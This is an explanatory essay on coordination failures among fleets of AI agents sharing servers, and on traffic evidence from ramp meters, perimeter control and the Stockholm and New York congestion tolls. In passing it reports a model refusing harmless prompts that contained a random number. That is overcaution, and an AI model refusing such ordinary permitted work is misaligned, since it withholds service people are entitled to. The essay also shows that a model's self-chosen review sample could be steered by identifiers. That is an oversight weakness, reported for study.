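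The first runs had no service failures. Service A could take six jobs a round and service B two, and the agents, running on GPT-6 Luna, saw how many requests each service had received and accepted in the previous round. All 12 groups of 16 agents behaved identically. Every agent first chose A, which took six. The ten refused agents all switched to B, which had been idle and had room for only two. The remaining eight all went back to A, which took six, and the last two finished a round later. The average job waited 1.25 rounds. When the researchers hid the request counts, refused agents mostly tried A again, and the average wait fell to 0.83 rounds. Full use of both services from the start would have cut it to 0.5.

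In the main experiment, A was down in rounds 0 and 1 and came back at full capacity in round 2. The status report was always two rounds old, so in rounds 2 and 3 it still listed A as unavailable. The group could use A's six places only if an agent tried a service marked as down.

Agents rarely did so without a hint. With the request counts visible, Luna agents missed 61% of their deadlines. Adding 69 words explaining that A might recover once and would then stay up, without saying when, cut this to 7%. A reminder of similar length about the report's timestamps cut it only to 52%. To isolate this step, the researchers also scripted the first two rounds so that 12 agents remained, all refused only by B. With the original instructions or the reminder, none of 1,152 choices went to A.

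Even with the explanation, the agents' choices depended heavily on the layout of the report. The researchers presented the same outdated figures either compactly, with one timestamp, or in a longer version that repeated the figures and gave each service its own timestamp. Among Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, 1% tried A after reading the compact version and 99% after the longer one. For Luna, the shares were 1% and 58%. With the longer version, nobody used B in 11 of 12 Haiku groups. Those groups completed an average of 6.1 out of a possible eight jobs, while Luna's divided groups completed 7.5.

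The request counts had caused herding in the runs without a failure, but they helped in the runs with one. Once one agent got a job through A, the success appeared in the next round's counts, before the status report showed it. Under the original instructions and the longer layout, Haiku agents missed 20% of deadlines when they saw the counts and 74% when they didn't. An operator who hides traffic data to prevent swings may also hide the earliest sign that a server is working again.

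### Nine agents and eight places

The researchers also scripted the first three rounds so that one agent had succeeded at A and nine agents remained for the final round. Only some groups saw a record of that success. A group completes min(a, 6) + min(b, 2) jobs, where a and b are the numbers of agents that choose A and B. Seven agents at A and two at B complete eight jobs, the most possible, while nine at A complete six.

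| Model | Choosing A without the record | Choosing A with the record | Jobs completed without it | Jobs completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 52% | almost 100% | 6.29 | 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45% | 100% | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 100% | 2.12 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 98% | 6.21 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 44% | 32% | 5.88 | 4.88 |

(Opus refused to answer the remaining 2% of requests with the record, and the researchers counted refusals as waiting.)

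The record was correct and nearly tripled Sol's output, but it still left capacity idle in every model because it gave all nine agents the same information. Agents with identical prompts choose A independently and with the same probability. The best such probability, about 0.74, averages 7.40 jobs, short of eight because the number of agents choosing B varies by chance. In four of the models the probability was close to 1, which gives six jobs. In Gemini it was about a third, which overfilled B and left half of A empty.

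Ezaki and colleagues checked this explanation by estimating the probabilities from 11 groups and using them to predict the result of the twelfth. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the predictions were off by 0.06 jobs on average.

Little of the loss comes from selfishness. An agent that expects the other eight to choose A has a six-in-nine chance of getting a place there and is certain of one at B, so it should switch. If all nine agents reasoned this way, each would choose A 81% of the time, and the group would complete 7.29 jobs, only 0.11 fewer than with the best independent choice. The agents didn't know that nine of them were left, but telling them made little difference. Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna's share of A choices rose with one report layout and fell with the other.

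Whether the crowding loses work depends on the amount of slack. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with one more round before the deadline, sending everyone to A lost no work, since A could finish all the jobs in time. When A recovered to a capacity of only three, Haiku again completed two fewer jobs than the group could have. In that setting, the success record lowered completions by Luna's groups from 4.71 to 3.75.

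### A different number for each agent

If the problem is that all the agents see the same input, giving each a different one might help, even if it is meaningless. The researchers added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without telling the agents to use it. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got its own. Both versions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so they differed only in whether the agents in a group shared a number.

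| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol sent 74% of its requests to A when the group shared a number and 73% when the numbers differed, but the agents were distributed differently within groups. With a shared number, 17 of 24 groups sent everyone to A, and the other seven sent most of their agents to B, where they completed only two to four jobs. With different numbers, nine groups completed all eight jobs.

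Sol seems to have applied a cut-off to the number. In a related test, none of the 150 agents with a number below 0.7 chose B, while 44 of the 66 others did. All 44 had numbers above 0.77, close to A's three-quarters share of the total capacity, though this doesn't show that the model calculated that share. The numbers had no effect on Haiku and almost none on Luna. Opus refused a third of the prompts that contained one. Private numbers can help a great deal or not at all, so operators have to test them on the model they use.

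An explicit rule should remove this dependence. Under a partial rule, agents with a number below 0.22 had to choose B and the rest could choose freely. Haiku's completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.33, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the agents free to choose also went to B. A complete rule, which also sent all the other agents to A, was more dependable. Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. Luna made two mistakes in 216 choices and completed 7.42.

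Ezaki and colleagues' conclusion that rules helped only where they fixed every agent's choice is a little too strict, because the partial rule did well when they repeated the test with the number of remaining agents displayed. Luna then completed 7.67 jobs, slightly more than under the complete rule. But the same partial rule had reduced Luna's total by one job in the earlier test, so its effect depends on what the agents it leaves free do. The complete rule fell short of eight jobs only because the number of agents that drew below 0.22 varied from group to group.

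A rule based on fixed positions can avoid that variation. *DPBench* (2026) tested five agents that each needed two resources, one shared with each neighbour. If every agent takes one and waits for the other, none can continue, which is called a deadlock. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents deadlocked in 90% of runs with the default prompt, but in none of 20 runs when the prompt also gave them an order for taking resources, based on each agent's number. Telling them to randomise their timing also ended the deadlocks, but throughput was much lower (0.28 against 0.73).

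Agents that differ from each other can still fail to coordinate if they don't know how to act on the difference. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents had to pick different targets. When they were labelled "Leader" and "Follower" and the model's sampling randomness was set to zero, they failed every run. With more randomness, they picked different targets on some steps but still collided on others.

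### Agents that turn an identifier into a decision

Agents in a fleet could spread out by choosing at random, but a language model has no random number generator of its own. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) examined what models use instead. Agents in groups of four each decided whether to take part in a task. Their shared goal was to minimise (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction taking part, so about a third should have taken part. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long random string of the kind that software attaches to records and sessions.

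Models with reasoning switched on used the identifier to decide whether to take part. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly read it as a number and took part if it was in the lowest third of the possible range. GPT-5.4 mini tended to take part if it was divisible by three. Models that used a cut-off gave the same answer 78% to 92% of the time when asked the same question twice with the same identifier, compared with about 50% for independent draws.

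With separate random identifiers, this works as well as rolling dice. The average loss for Sol and Gemini was 0.04 to 0.05, and independent draws would give 0.056. Other identifiers caused two different failures:

- When all four agents had the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's. Each agent still took part about a third of the time, so a check on individual agents would have found nothing wrong. The loss rose to about 0.2, worse than if nobody had ever taken part (0.11).
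- When the agents had different identifiers in a common format that begins with the time of creation, about 94% of them took part. Identifiers created in 2026 all begin with low digits, so every one of them falls in the lowest third of the range. The loss was almost 0.4.

For rare actions, the date alone could determine whether Sol acted. A 2026 identifier of this kind sits about 1/157 of the way up the range. Sol nearly always acted when given a target of 1/145 and almost never when given a target of 1/170.

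Telling the agents to choose "at random and independently of the other agents" helped only partly. Groups that shared an identifier still agreed unanimously 61% of the time with Sol and 69% with Gemini, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent choices. When the researchers described the identifier as belonging to a record instead of the agent, Sol used it less and Gemini mostly stopped taking part.

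Giving each model a private random number worked far better. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and Luna took part exactly when their number was below one third. Luna had not used such numbers in the server experiment, but there its reasoning was turned off and its prompt gave no target fraction.

In the same study, agents were asked to send a random 1% of customer requests to a human reviewer. Sol picked 17 of 1,008 requests, a reasonable-looking number, but all 17 were among the 18 requests with the lowest identifiers, so anyone who controlled the identifiers could avoid review. When ordinary software supplied a random number with each request, all four models tested followed it at least 99.6% of the time.

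In a fleet, code should make the random choices. A client library that adds a random delay before a retry, as OpenAI advises, spreads the retries out. An agent asked to think of a random delay might derive it from a ticket number that 50 other agents can also see. The rule of two random choices has the same requirement, since it only works if the pair of candidate servers varies from agent to agent.

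### The same state in another format

The layout effect in the server experiment has a parallel in a simpler setting. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle. At each of 100 steps, an agent read a description of the others' relative positions, then moved forward, moved back or stayed. The agents had no goal. The researchers measured whether they ended up bunched together.

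One description was a short set of summary statistics. The other two were histograms of the number of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle, and they differed only in whether the labels gave the centre or the edges of each section. The researchers ran every description from the same six starting arrangements, with two step sizes.

GPT-5.4 mini agents bunched together in all 12 runs with the summary and in none with either histogram. With large steps, however, Claude agents bunched together in all six runs with each histogram and in none with the summary. With small steps, Claude's results were mixed.

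The summary leaves out detail that the histograms contain, so this comparison mixes content and presentation. Further tests separated the two by showing models the same frozen arrangement in several forms. GPT made noticeably different moves depending on which of the two histograms it saw, though their data were identical. Putting the summary figures in a table also changed its moves noticeably, but had no effect for more than half of the arrangements. Adding irrelevant text around the figures had a larger effect. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test whether such changes in presentation alone can make a whole group bunch together or prevent it from doing so.

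If an agent's position on the circle represents when it sends a request, bunching represents a traffic peak. The comparison is loose, because agents with a goal may pay more attention to a report's content than agents without one. But in the server experiment, where agents did have a goal, changing only the report's layout moved the share of Haiku agents trying A from 1% to 99%. Redesigning a status page for agents may therefore also change the traffic.

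### Claiming a scarce unit

In the server experiment, agents chose where to go, but in another group of studies they choose whether to go at all. These studies use the El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994 and named after a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. Everyone decides at the same time, so if they all trust the same forecast of how full the bar will be, their choices make it wrong.

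Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to claim one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two units. An agent gained a point if it claimed when demand was within capacity, or held back when demand exceeded it. Otherwise, it lost a point. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players. The experiment had 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds each.

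When four agents shared a resource with two units of capacity, groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 53.8%. If each agent had flipped a coin to decide whether to use the resource, the rate would have been 31%.

The coin flip is a demanding benchmark because the scoring didn't reward agents for avoiding overload itself. Under this scoring, the equilibrium in which all four agents behave alike has each claiming the resource about 65% of the time, which overloads it in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it about that often, as one would expect from agents pursuing their own score. Only the larger models overloaded it clearly more often.

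Mori and Johnson also warn that the runs differed in more than model size, such as in the personality given in the prompt and the method of adding randomness. In groups of three large models competing for one unit, changing only the personality from cautious to optimistic raised the share of rounds in which the agents overloaded it from 25% to 89%. The evidence that more capable models are worse at sharing is therefore suggestive at best, and all of these models are now old.

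Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied the capacity from one to six units. Seven agents competed for these units over 500 rounds, with 20 repetitions. The agents ran on very small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, chosen to represent software on devices without a reliable connection. Each model received only recent demand figures and predicted the next one. Separate code compared this prediction with the capacity to calculate the agent's probability of claiming a unit. Each agent also had a tendency to follow or oppose its model's prediction, which in some versions it adjusted through trial and error.

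When the resource had fewer units than about half the number of agents, groups with different models and this kind of learning overloaded it more than the simplest group did. When it had more units, their overload fell almost to zero. The "intelligence" in the title means variety and learning, and the study didn't compare weaker with stronger models.

Each agent in the simplest group claimed a unit with a fixed probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, so this was not really a group of language models. A group of identical models that learned did worst under scarcity. The results favour calibrated random choice over both kinds of learning group, but they don't show that mixing models is worse than using copies of one.

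The good result with ample capacity also needs qualifying. The learning agents tended to split into opposing factions, typically of three, three and one. In the version where agents could sense these factions, total demand stayed at around three or four whatever the capacity. Three or four claims overload a resource with two units and fit easily within six, which explains why the switch comes near one half. But with six units, two or three went unused. The calibrated coins overload the resource in 26% to 36% of rounds at every capacity, but they use more of the available capacity. Overload rates don't measure idle capacity, which an operator of a model server would count as a cost.

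*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) varied what agents could see of one another while keeping capacity fixed. Ten copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, played 20 rounds, each with room for seven agents. Every agent saw a summary of the last round's outcome, and the researchers let some agents also see the past choices of particular others. The group tended to do worse as the researchers revealed more of these choices, though not at every step. With the amount of information fixed, the group did worst when it was arranged in two clusters whose members mostly saw choices from their own cluster.

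In five other games, the same agents often benefited from seeing more, especially where success meant agreeing on something. Ilami and Heydari infer that visibility spreads whatever the group is already doing, which helps when that behavior is useful and hurts when it causes crowding. They tested only one crowding game and one model. They also had to change the wording to make going to the bar seem the desirable default, because otherwise all the agents stayed at home.

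Agents that can talk to one another may do better. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), as summarised by Mori and Johnson, 20 communicating agents formed social groups and attendance settled slightly above capacity.

### From small games to working fleets

Most of these groups had between three and 17 agents, and larger fleets could do better or worse. If agents choose independently, chance variation matters less as the group grows. If their choices are even slightly correlated, it matters more. Mori and Johnson give the formula for the variance of total demand from N agents that each claim with probability p:

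variance = N × p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. With four agents, p = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.1, the typical swing in demand rises from 1.0 to 1.1 agents, which nobody would notice. With 100 agents it rises from 5 to 16.5. A small game can therefore make a model look safe when a large fleet of its copies wouldn't be.

Success in pairs doesn't guarantee success in larger groups either. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had copies of each of 13 models play single-round games without communicating, and told them that the other players were the same model. Copies did well when they had to choose the same option and often badly when they had to choose different ones. The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better than the rest in two-player games. In games with four to six agents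 and three options, nearly all of the 11 open models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. The researchers didn't run the two strongest models in these larger games because of the cost, so it is unclear whether they would have done well there too.

The identical prompts in the server experiment are probably its least realistic feature. Working agents have different tasks and conversation histories, which may spread out their choices by accident. In the identifier study, Sol's choices varied with the wording of irrelevant subject lines. In groups without identifiers, reasoning helped more when each agent saw a different subject line than when all saw the same one. But a model that ignores a private number may ignore such differences too. Many fleets also start their agents from one template and show them the same status page, which makes them more like the agents in the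 experiment.

Real agents can usually try again, and many jobs have hours to spare. In the server experiment, the extra round was enough to remove the loss. Wasted capacity matters most where capacity expires and deadlines are hard, as with a nightly token budget or a merge queue before a release. In other cases, crowding mostly delays work, as it did in the runs without a failure.

The same prompt doesn't always produce the same behaviour, which makes a fleet harder to tune. In four sets of runs in October 2026 with an identical prompt, 27%, 51%, 41% and 52% of Luna agents chose A without the success record. A warning or mix of messages balanced for one week's behaviour, like the partial warnings in the two-road game, could be unbalanced the next.

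An operator that owns all the agents can avoid most of these difficulties by making the choice for them. Ezaki and colleagues propose comparing an AI coordinator that sees all pending jobs with a simple scheduler that tracks the remaining capacity, but they haven't run that test. In the final round of their game, a scheduler with the right capacities could have completed eight jobs, the maximum possible, just by sending seven jobs to A and two to B.

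## Field evidence from roads

The experimenter in a laboratory game knows how long each trip would have taken on another route, but road authorities have to estimate how traffic would have moved without the meter or the toll. They usually base the estimate on an earlier period or on other places, and many of the disagreements below come from that estimate. Authorities rarely just assign drivers to routes, so the field evidence concerns metering, tolls and guidance.

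### How a ramp meter sets its rate

The controller behind a ramp meter doesn't know how many cars are on their way. One of the most widely used rules, ALINEA, manages with a single measurement. The engineer Markos Papageorgiou proposed it in the early 1990s, and Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2026), in *sumoITScontrol*, include it in a collection of controllers for traffic simulations. A detector in the motorway, 40 to 100 metres past the ramp, measures occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle is above it. At regular intervals, the controller then updates the ramp signal:

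r(t) = r(t−1) + K × (c* − c(t))

Here r is the share of the signal cycle that is green, c(t) is the measured occupancy and c* is the target, which can be the occupancy at which the motorway carries the most traffic. K sets how strongly the signal reacts.

Suppose the target is 20%, and the green share falls by two points for each point of occupancy above the target and rises by two for each point below. The signal is green 60% of the time when the detector reads 25%, so the green share drops to 50%. The next reading is 22%, so it drops to 46%. If occupancy then settles at 20%, the green share stays at 46%. The rule needs no estimate of demand or capacity, because it keeps adjusting the green share until the reading matches the target. If K is too large, though, the signal overshoots and traffic swings back and forth.

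Occupancy works better here than a count of passing cars. A low count can mean either an empty road or a jam, but occupancy is low on an empty road and high in a jam. For the same reason, an operator metering a model server would probably learn more from how full the server's cache is than from how many requests it completes.

Holding cars back on a ramp creates a queue that can spill into the streets behind it. Operators can limit this by setting a minimum share of green time. A refinement called HERO also spreads the waiting across ramps. When the queue on one ramp passes a threshold, ramps further upstream hold back more cars until that queue falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the thresholds keeps the system from repeatedly switching on and off.

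### The autumn without meters

By 2000, Minnesota had about 430 ramp meters on some 210 miles of freeway around Minneapolis and St Paul. Some residents doubted that they helped, and the state legislature ordered a shutdown to find out. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) compares traffic from 11 September to 15 October 2000, when the meters ran as usual, with traffic from 16 October to 8 December, when they all flashed yellow and let cars through. The consultants collected data for five weeks in each period, mainly on four freeway corridors, and skipped the first week after the shutdown so that drivers could adjust. Message signs and accident response kept working, so the comparison separates the effect of metering from theirs. The region used a network-wide rule, so the study tested metering in general, not ALINEA.

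| Average across the test corridors, peak periods | Meters on | Meters off |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway speed | 53.5 mph | 46.1 mph |
| Time to drive the test section, about nine miles | 10.8 minutes | 13.2 minutes |
| Typical variation in that time (standard deviation) | 2.1 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Vehicles on the freeway | 14,442 | 13,168 |
| Time spent on the ramp | 2.6 minutes | 0.3 minutes |

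Without the meters, the freeways carried 14% fewer vehicle-miles of traffic at the busiest times, even though the open ramps let cars in faster. This is the strongest point in favour of metering.

The average driver gained much less than one would expect from the speeds. Without meters, the test section took about 2.5 minutes longer, but drivers saved 2.3 minutes on the ramp, so metering saved someone who waited at a meter and then drove the whole section only about nine seconds. The gains went mainly to people who didn't wait at a meter or who made longer trips. Only 54% of peak travellers in these corridors regularly met a working meter, and the average freeway trip was more than twice as long as the test section.

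The full *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* reports uneven results across corridors. On southbound I-494 in the morning, shutting off the meters added 4.9 minutes to the drive and saved 2.8 on the ramp. On northbound I-35W it added 0.8 minutes and saved 3.1, so drivers who used a meter there were better off without it. The same was true in three of the eight combinations of corridor, direction and time of day. In surveys, people on I-494 tended to think their trips had become longer, and people on I-35W tended to think theirs had become shorter.

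A ramp meter delays long and short trips by about the same amount. Similarly, an agent task that makes hundreds of calls could make up for a single wait at the start, while a task with two calls might lose more time than it saves. Limiting each call separately would distribute the delay differently across tasks.

Cambridge Systematics estimated the yearly benefit of metering at about $40 million, against $2.6 million for running the meters. Hardly any of the benefit came from shorter average trips, which saved 25,000 hours a year, or about 100 hours per working day across the region. Fewer unexpected delays were worth $25 million and fewer crashes $18 million, but the faster traffic used $8 million more fuel. The split between these benefits is uncertain because the consultants extrapolated from four corridors to the whole region. A separate analysis of the afternoon peak, *Travel Time Variability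 After A Shock*, values the gain in predictability at about 37% of the gain in average travel time. It also found that meters help long trips more than short ones.

Peak-period crashes on the metered freeways rose from 261 to 476 after the shutdown. Part of the rise was seasonal, since the days were getting shorter and the weather worse. Based on earlier years, Cambridge Systematics expected 377 crashes in the second period even with meters, so the actual count was 26% higher than expected. Side-swipe crashes tripled, which fits the idea that meters break up clusters of cars that would otherwise merge together.

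The study's main weakness is that the meters were off only in the later, darker weeks. It also had no comparison with a similar city without a shutdown. The consultants found that speeds differed between wet and dry days but pooled all valid observations, so the weather may explain some of the slowdown. Eight weeks was also too short to show whether people would have moved house, changed jobs or found other routes. However, the average speed loss was large, and the 14% loss in throughput was close to the average of 18% in 12 earlier evaluations elsewhere, which ranged from zero to 86%.

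During the shutdown, the freeways carried about 1,275 fewer vehicles per corridor in each peak period. The missing vehicles didn't turn up on the parallel main roads that the consultants monitored. Some drivers left earlier, and others may have used smaller streets or stayed at home. Studies of metering that assume a fixed number of trips would not capture these changes.

During the shutdown, 70% of corridor users wanted the meters modified, about 20% wanted them off for good and 10% wanted them to run as before. Minnesota shortened the meters' hours and made the signals change faster. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, freeway speeds were 5 to 10% lower in 2001 than in 2000. The looser settings may have contributed, but comparing two years can't separate their effect from that of traffic growth. In 2002 the state began to introduce automatic timing that accounted for both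 freeway conditions and the length of the ramp queues.

### When a district has too many cars

When a district holds too many cars, queues stretch back across junctions and block traffic going in other directions, so the district completes fewer trips per hour than it did with fewer cars. Engineers call the curve that links the number of cars in an area to its throughput the macroscopic fundamental diagram. The standard road formula in the theory section leaves out this drop in throughput, because it has delay rising with traffic but every car eventually getting through.

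For example, a hypothetical district completes the most trips, 30,000 an hour, with 10,000 cars inside. As more cars enter, that rate falls in a straight line, reaching zero at 40,000 cars.

| Cars inside | Trips completed per hour | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 20 minutes |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 minutes |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 100 minutes |
| 40,000 | 0 | no end |

The district can easily handle 20,000 cars entering per hour if it starts below its peak. If an accident or a football match has already put 25,000 cars inside, trips finish more slowly than new cars enter, and the district fills up until nothing moves.

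Perimeter control prevents this by holding cars at the edge, usually with longer red lights on the streets that lead in. In the example, the operator would hold back arrivals until the number of cars inside fell to 10,000. The district would then complete 30,000 trips an hour, enough to serve the 20,000 new arrivals and clear 10,000 cars from the queue outside each hour. A feedback rule like ALINEA can do this if it uses the number of cars in the district instead of occupancy at one point.

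The best-known evidence that real districts follow such a curve comes from a 2008 study by Nikolas Geroliminis and Carlos Daganzo, who measured traffic across about 10 square kilometres of central Yokohama, Japan. Readings from single detectors were scattered widely, since one street can be jammed while the next is empty. When they averaged about 500 detectors, the scatter nearly vanished, and speed fell along a smooth curve as the density of cars rose. Detectors measure only the traffic near them, so they added GPS data from 140 taxis, keeping only trips with passengers on board. The combined estimates also lay close to a smooth curve. They also found a fixed relation between the average flow on the streets and the rate at which cars completed their trips, so an authority can estimate the completion rate from the flow.

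These observations come from one city centre, where nobody intervened in the traffic. They show that the number of cars predicts how well the district works, but not how much Yokohama would gain from holding cars outside. Later measurements in other cities found more scatter, particularly when congestion was uneven across the district. A district-wide count can then hide a jam in one corner. Zurich has long used signals to hold traffic back on the approaches to its centre, but most published estimates of the gain from perimeter control come from simulations.

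The curve matters for tolls as well as signals. Jalota and colleagues used it in a model of a city and found that, when throughput rises and falls in straight lines as in the table, the toll that raises the most money keeps the district at its peak throughput. A model server whose cache overflows has a curve of the same general shape, so it may be better to control the number of agents working at once than their rate of requests.

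### Tolls in Stockholm and New York

Stockholm charged drivers to cross the edge of its centre in a trial in the first half of 2006. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026) summarises results from the transport economist Jonas Eliasson, who found that traffic fell by about 20%. When the trial ended, traffic rose most of the way back. The city brought the charge back permanently in 2007, and the reduction lasted. Because traffic changed each time the charge did, it is much less likely that something else caused the drop. Support for the charge among residents rose from 36% beforehand to 66% a year later.

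New York's congestion charge began on 5 January 2025. A car that enters Manhattan at or below 60th Street pays $9 once a day in peak hours and $2.25 at night. Two highways along the edge, the FDR Drive and the West Side Highway, are exempt. Taxis and ride-hailing cars add $0.75 or $1.50 to each trip instead of paying the daily toll.

The MTA, which runs the scheme, counts the vehicles that enter. Its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) puts entries between January and October 2025 at 11% below the expected number, a reduction of more than 21 million vehicles. The expected number comes from counts on one Wednesday each October in 2022 and 2023, adjusted for the season and for weekends with data from bridges and tunnels. The estimate is reasonable, but the 11% would also include the effects of other changes in the city since 2023.

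The MTA estimates that driving inside the zone fell by 7.1%. That figure is the average of two models from a data company, and the models' totals imply falls of 3.7% and 10.5%. During peak toll hours, speeds on the zone's streets and the exempt highways combined were 4.6% higher than the year before. Speeds on the bridges and tunnels leading into the zone were 23% higher in the morning rush.

Drivers also changed when they travelled. The hour before the peak toll starts, from 4 to 5 a.m., was the only one with more entries than in earlier years. Entries fell especially sharply in the first two hours of the peak toll, and by close to 20% in the last two. Car drivers shifted their trips around these boundaries, but trucks and taxis didn't. Truck entries fell by only about 2%. The two-level toll therefore spread out some demand, mostly among people who could choose when to travel.

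#### Compared with what?

Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used trips recorded by Google Maps to estimate that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%, more than twice the MTA's figure. Their method, generalized synthetic control, finds the pattern of speeds in other large American cities that best matched New York's before the toll, and uses it to predict what New York's speeds would have been without the toll. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted speeds.

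The MTA's figure is the change from the year before, so it includes the effects of everything else that happened in 2025. It also covers the exempt highways, where traffic grew in places. Cook and colleagues instead estimate the change caused by the toll, provided that the other cities continued to track New York. Their estimate has changed as more data came in. The first version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), covered only the first two months of the toll and gave 15%.

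This distinction helps explain an apparent conflict in the newest figures. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) found that fewer vehicles were entering the zone than in the first year, yet the city's indicator of taxi speeds had fallen, while the state's before-and-after speeds had risen. Streets can become slower because of construction, double parking or more pedestrians and still be faster than they would have been without a toll. The count of entries is also limited because, as the US Transportation Research Board (TRB) notes, the MTA no longer maintains the baseline it used for the first year.

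Prajapati's much larger estimate deserves little weight. The paper compared streets in the zone with Manhattan streets just north of it and found a 42% fall in traffic, along with 25% more traffic on East River bridges. A 42% fall is hard to reconcile with an 11% fall in entries, and the MTA's data show about 4% less driving on the crossings. Streets just outside a toll zone are also a poor comparison because the toll affects them too. If drivers divert to them, the gap between the two groups grows without any extra reduction inside the zone. Prajapati's estimates for peak and off-peak hours, equivalent to falls of 38% and 27%, are both smaller than the overall figure, which suggests that the result depends on details of the method.

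*Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) found the same problem in data on visits and spending. A comparison of areas within New York suggested that visits to Manhattan fell by 6.5%, but the change was no longer significant after the analysis accounted for how people travel between neighbourhoods. An operator that tests a price or a limit on half of its agents would face the same difficulty, because both halves share the same servers.

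#### Outside the zone

In theory, a toll on part of a network could push traffic onto the free roads or take cars off them. Cook and colleagues found that in New York, the toll mostly took cars off the free roads. In the first version of their paper, they sorted roads outside the toll zone by the share of their traffic that had continued into the zone before the toll. Speeds rose 16% on roads where that share was at least 80%, and 4% on roads where it was under 20%.

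These small gains add up because so many trips never enter the zone. Draft slides from the same team, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, give daily totals for private cars in the first half of 2025.

| | Trips that pay | Trips that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Hours saved per day | 12,780 | 89,930 |
| Time saved per trip | about 2.8 minutes | about 12 seconds |
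| Value to drivers, after tolls | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

The values assume that an hour is worth $40 to a driver and leave out how the city uses the money. Under these assumptions, people who pay lose on average, but drivers who never pay save seven times as many hours as those who do. The total is sensitive to measurement error because a saving of 12 seconds per trip is hard to detect and the team multiplies it by 27 million.

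Not every road benefited. Speeds on streets in the Bronx fell by 2.5% in the first two months. Peak-hour traffic on the exempt FDR Drive rose by up to 12%, although the MTA found that trips on the monitored stretch took less than a minute longer. At one junction near the Queens–Midtown Tunnel, modelled delays rose by 22 to 29 seconds, and the city gave the cross street three more seconds of green light. Results have also varied in other cities. London's charge reduced traffic on the free roads leading into the centre, while Milan's increased it on free roads that drivers could use instead.

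In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) found that ambulance response times improved, with little sign that delays had moved to adjacent areas. At about the same time, the fire department had changed its rules on which hospital to use, so they compared places on either side of the zone's boundary, a comparison that the rule change doesn't distort.

The speed gains depended on how congested each road already was. Removing a few cars hardly changes speeds on a road that is almost empty or far past its breaking point, but it can help a great deal in the range between. Cook and colleagues estimated that the Queensboro Bridge and the Holland Tunnel lost similar amounts of traffic, yet the bridge gained over 5 mph more because it had been in that middle range. In the MTA's figures for the morning rush, the tunnel gained more, 5.4 mph against the bridge's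 3.5, so which roads are in the middle range may depend on the time of day. An operator with a limited budget for steering agents would want to find out which endpoints are in that range, and when.

New York's toll is crude compared with the theory because it ignores how far a car drives in the zone and changes only twice a day. In the model by Jalota and colleagues, with conditions matched to the current toll, the best fixed toll still raises about 97% of the revenue of the best changing toll and adds less than 1% to the total cost of travel, though these figures are model estimates rather than field measurements.

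### Whether freed capacity fills up again

When a road becomes faster, more people want to use it. Anthony Downs suggested in 1962 that new drivers would cancel out the gain from a wider road, an effect now known as induced demand. In 2011, Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found that driving in American cities grew roughly in proportion to the length of highway lanes, so extra lanes did little for speed. Their evidence is observational and covers decades, and its main difficulty is that authorities build roads where they expect traffic to grow. Duranton and Turner tried to separate the effect of new roads from this expected growth by using historical data, including old railway and exploration routes, which influenced where highways went but have little to do with recent demand.

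A new lane makes driving faster, so people drive more. A toll also frees up space, but drivers have to pay to use it. The evidence so far fits this. Stockholm's traffic reduction lasted after the charge became permanent, and fewer vehicles entered New York's toll zone after twenty months than in the first year. New York's weekday speed gain went from 8.6% in March 2025 to 2.1% in October, but it was 5.8% in August, so the monthly figures don't show a steady decline.

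Ramp meters fall between the two. Drivers may start using a freeway when it gets faster, but the wait on the ramp grows as more of them do. The reverse happened in the Minnesota shutdown, when the freeway got worse and some trips disappeared.

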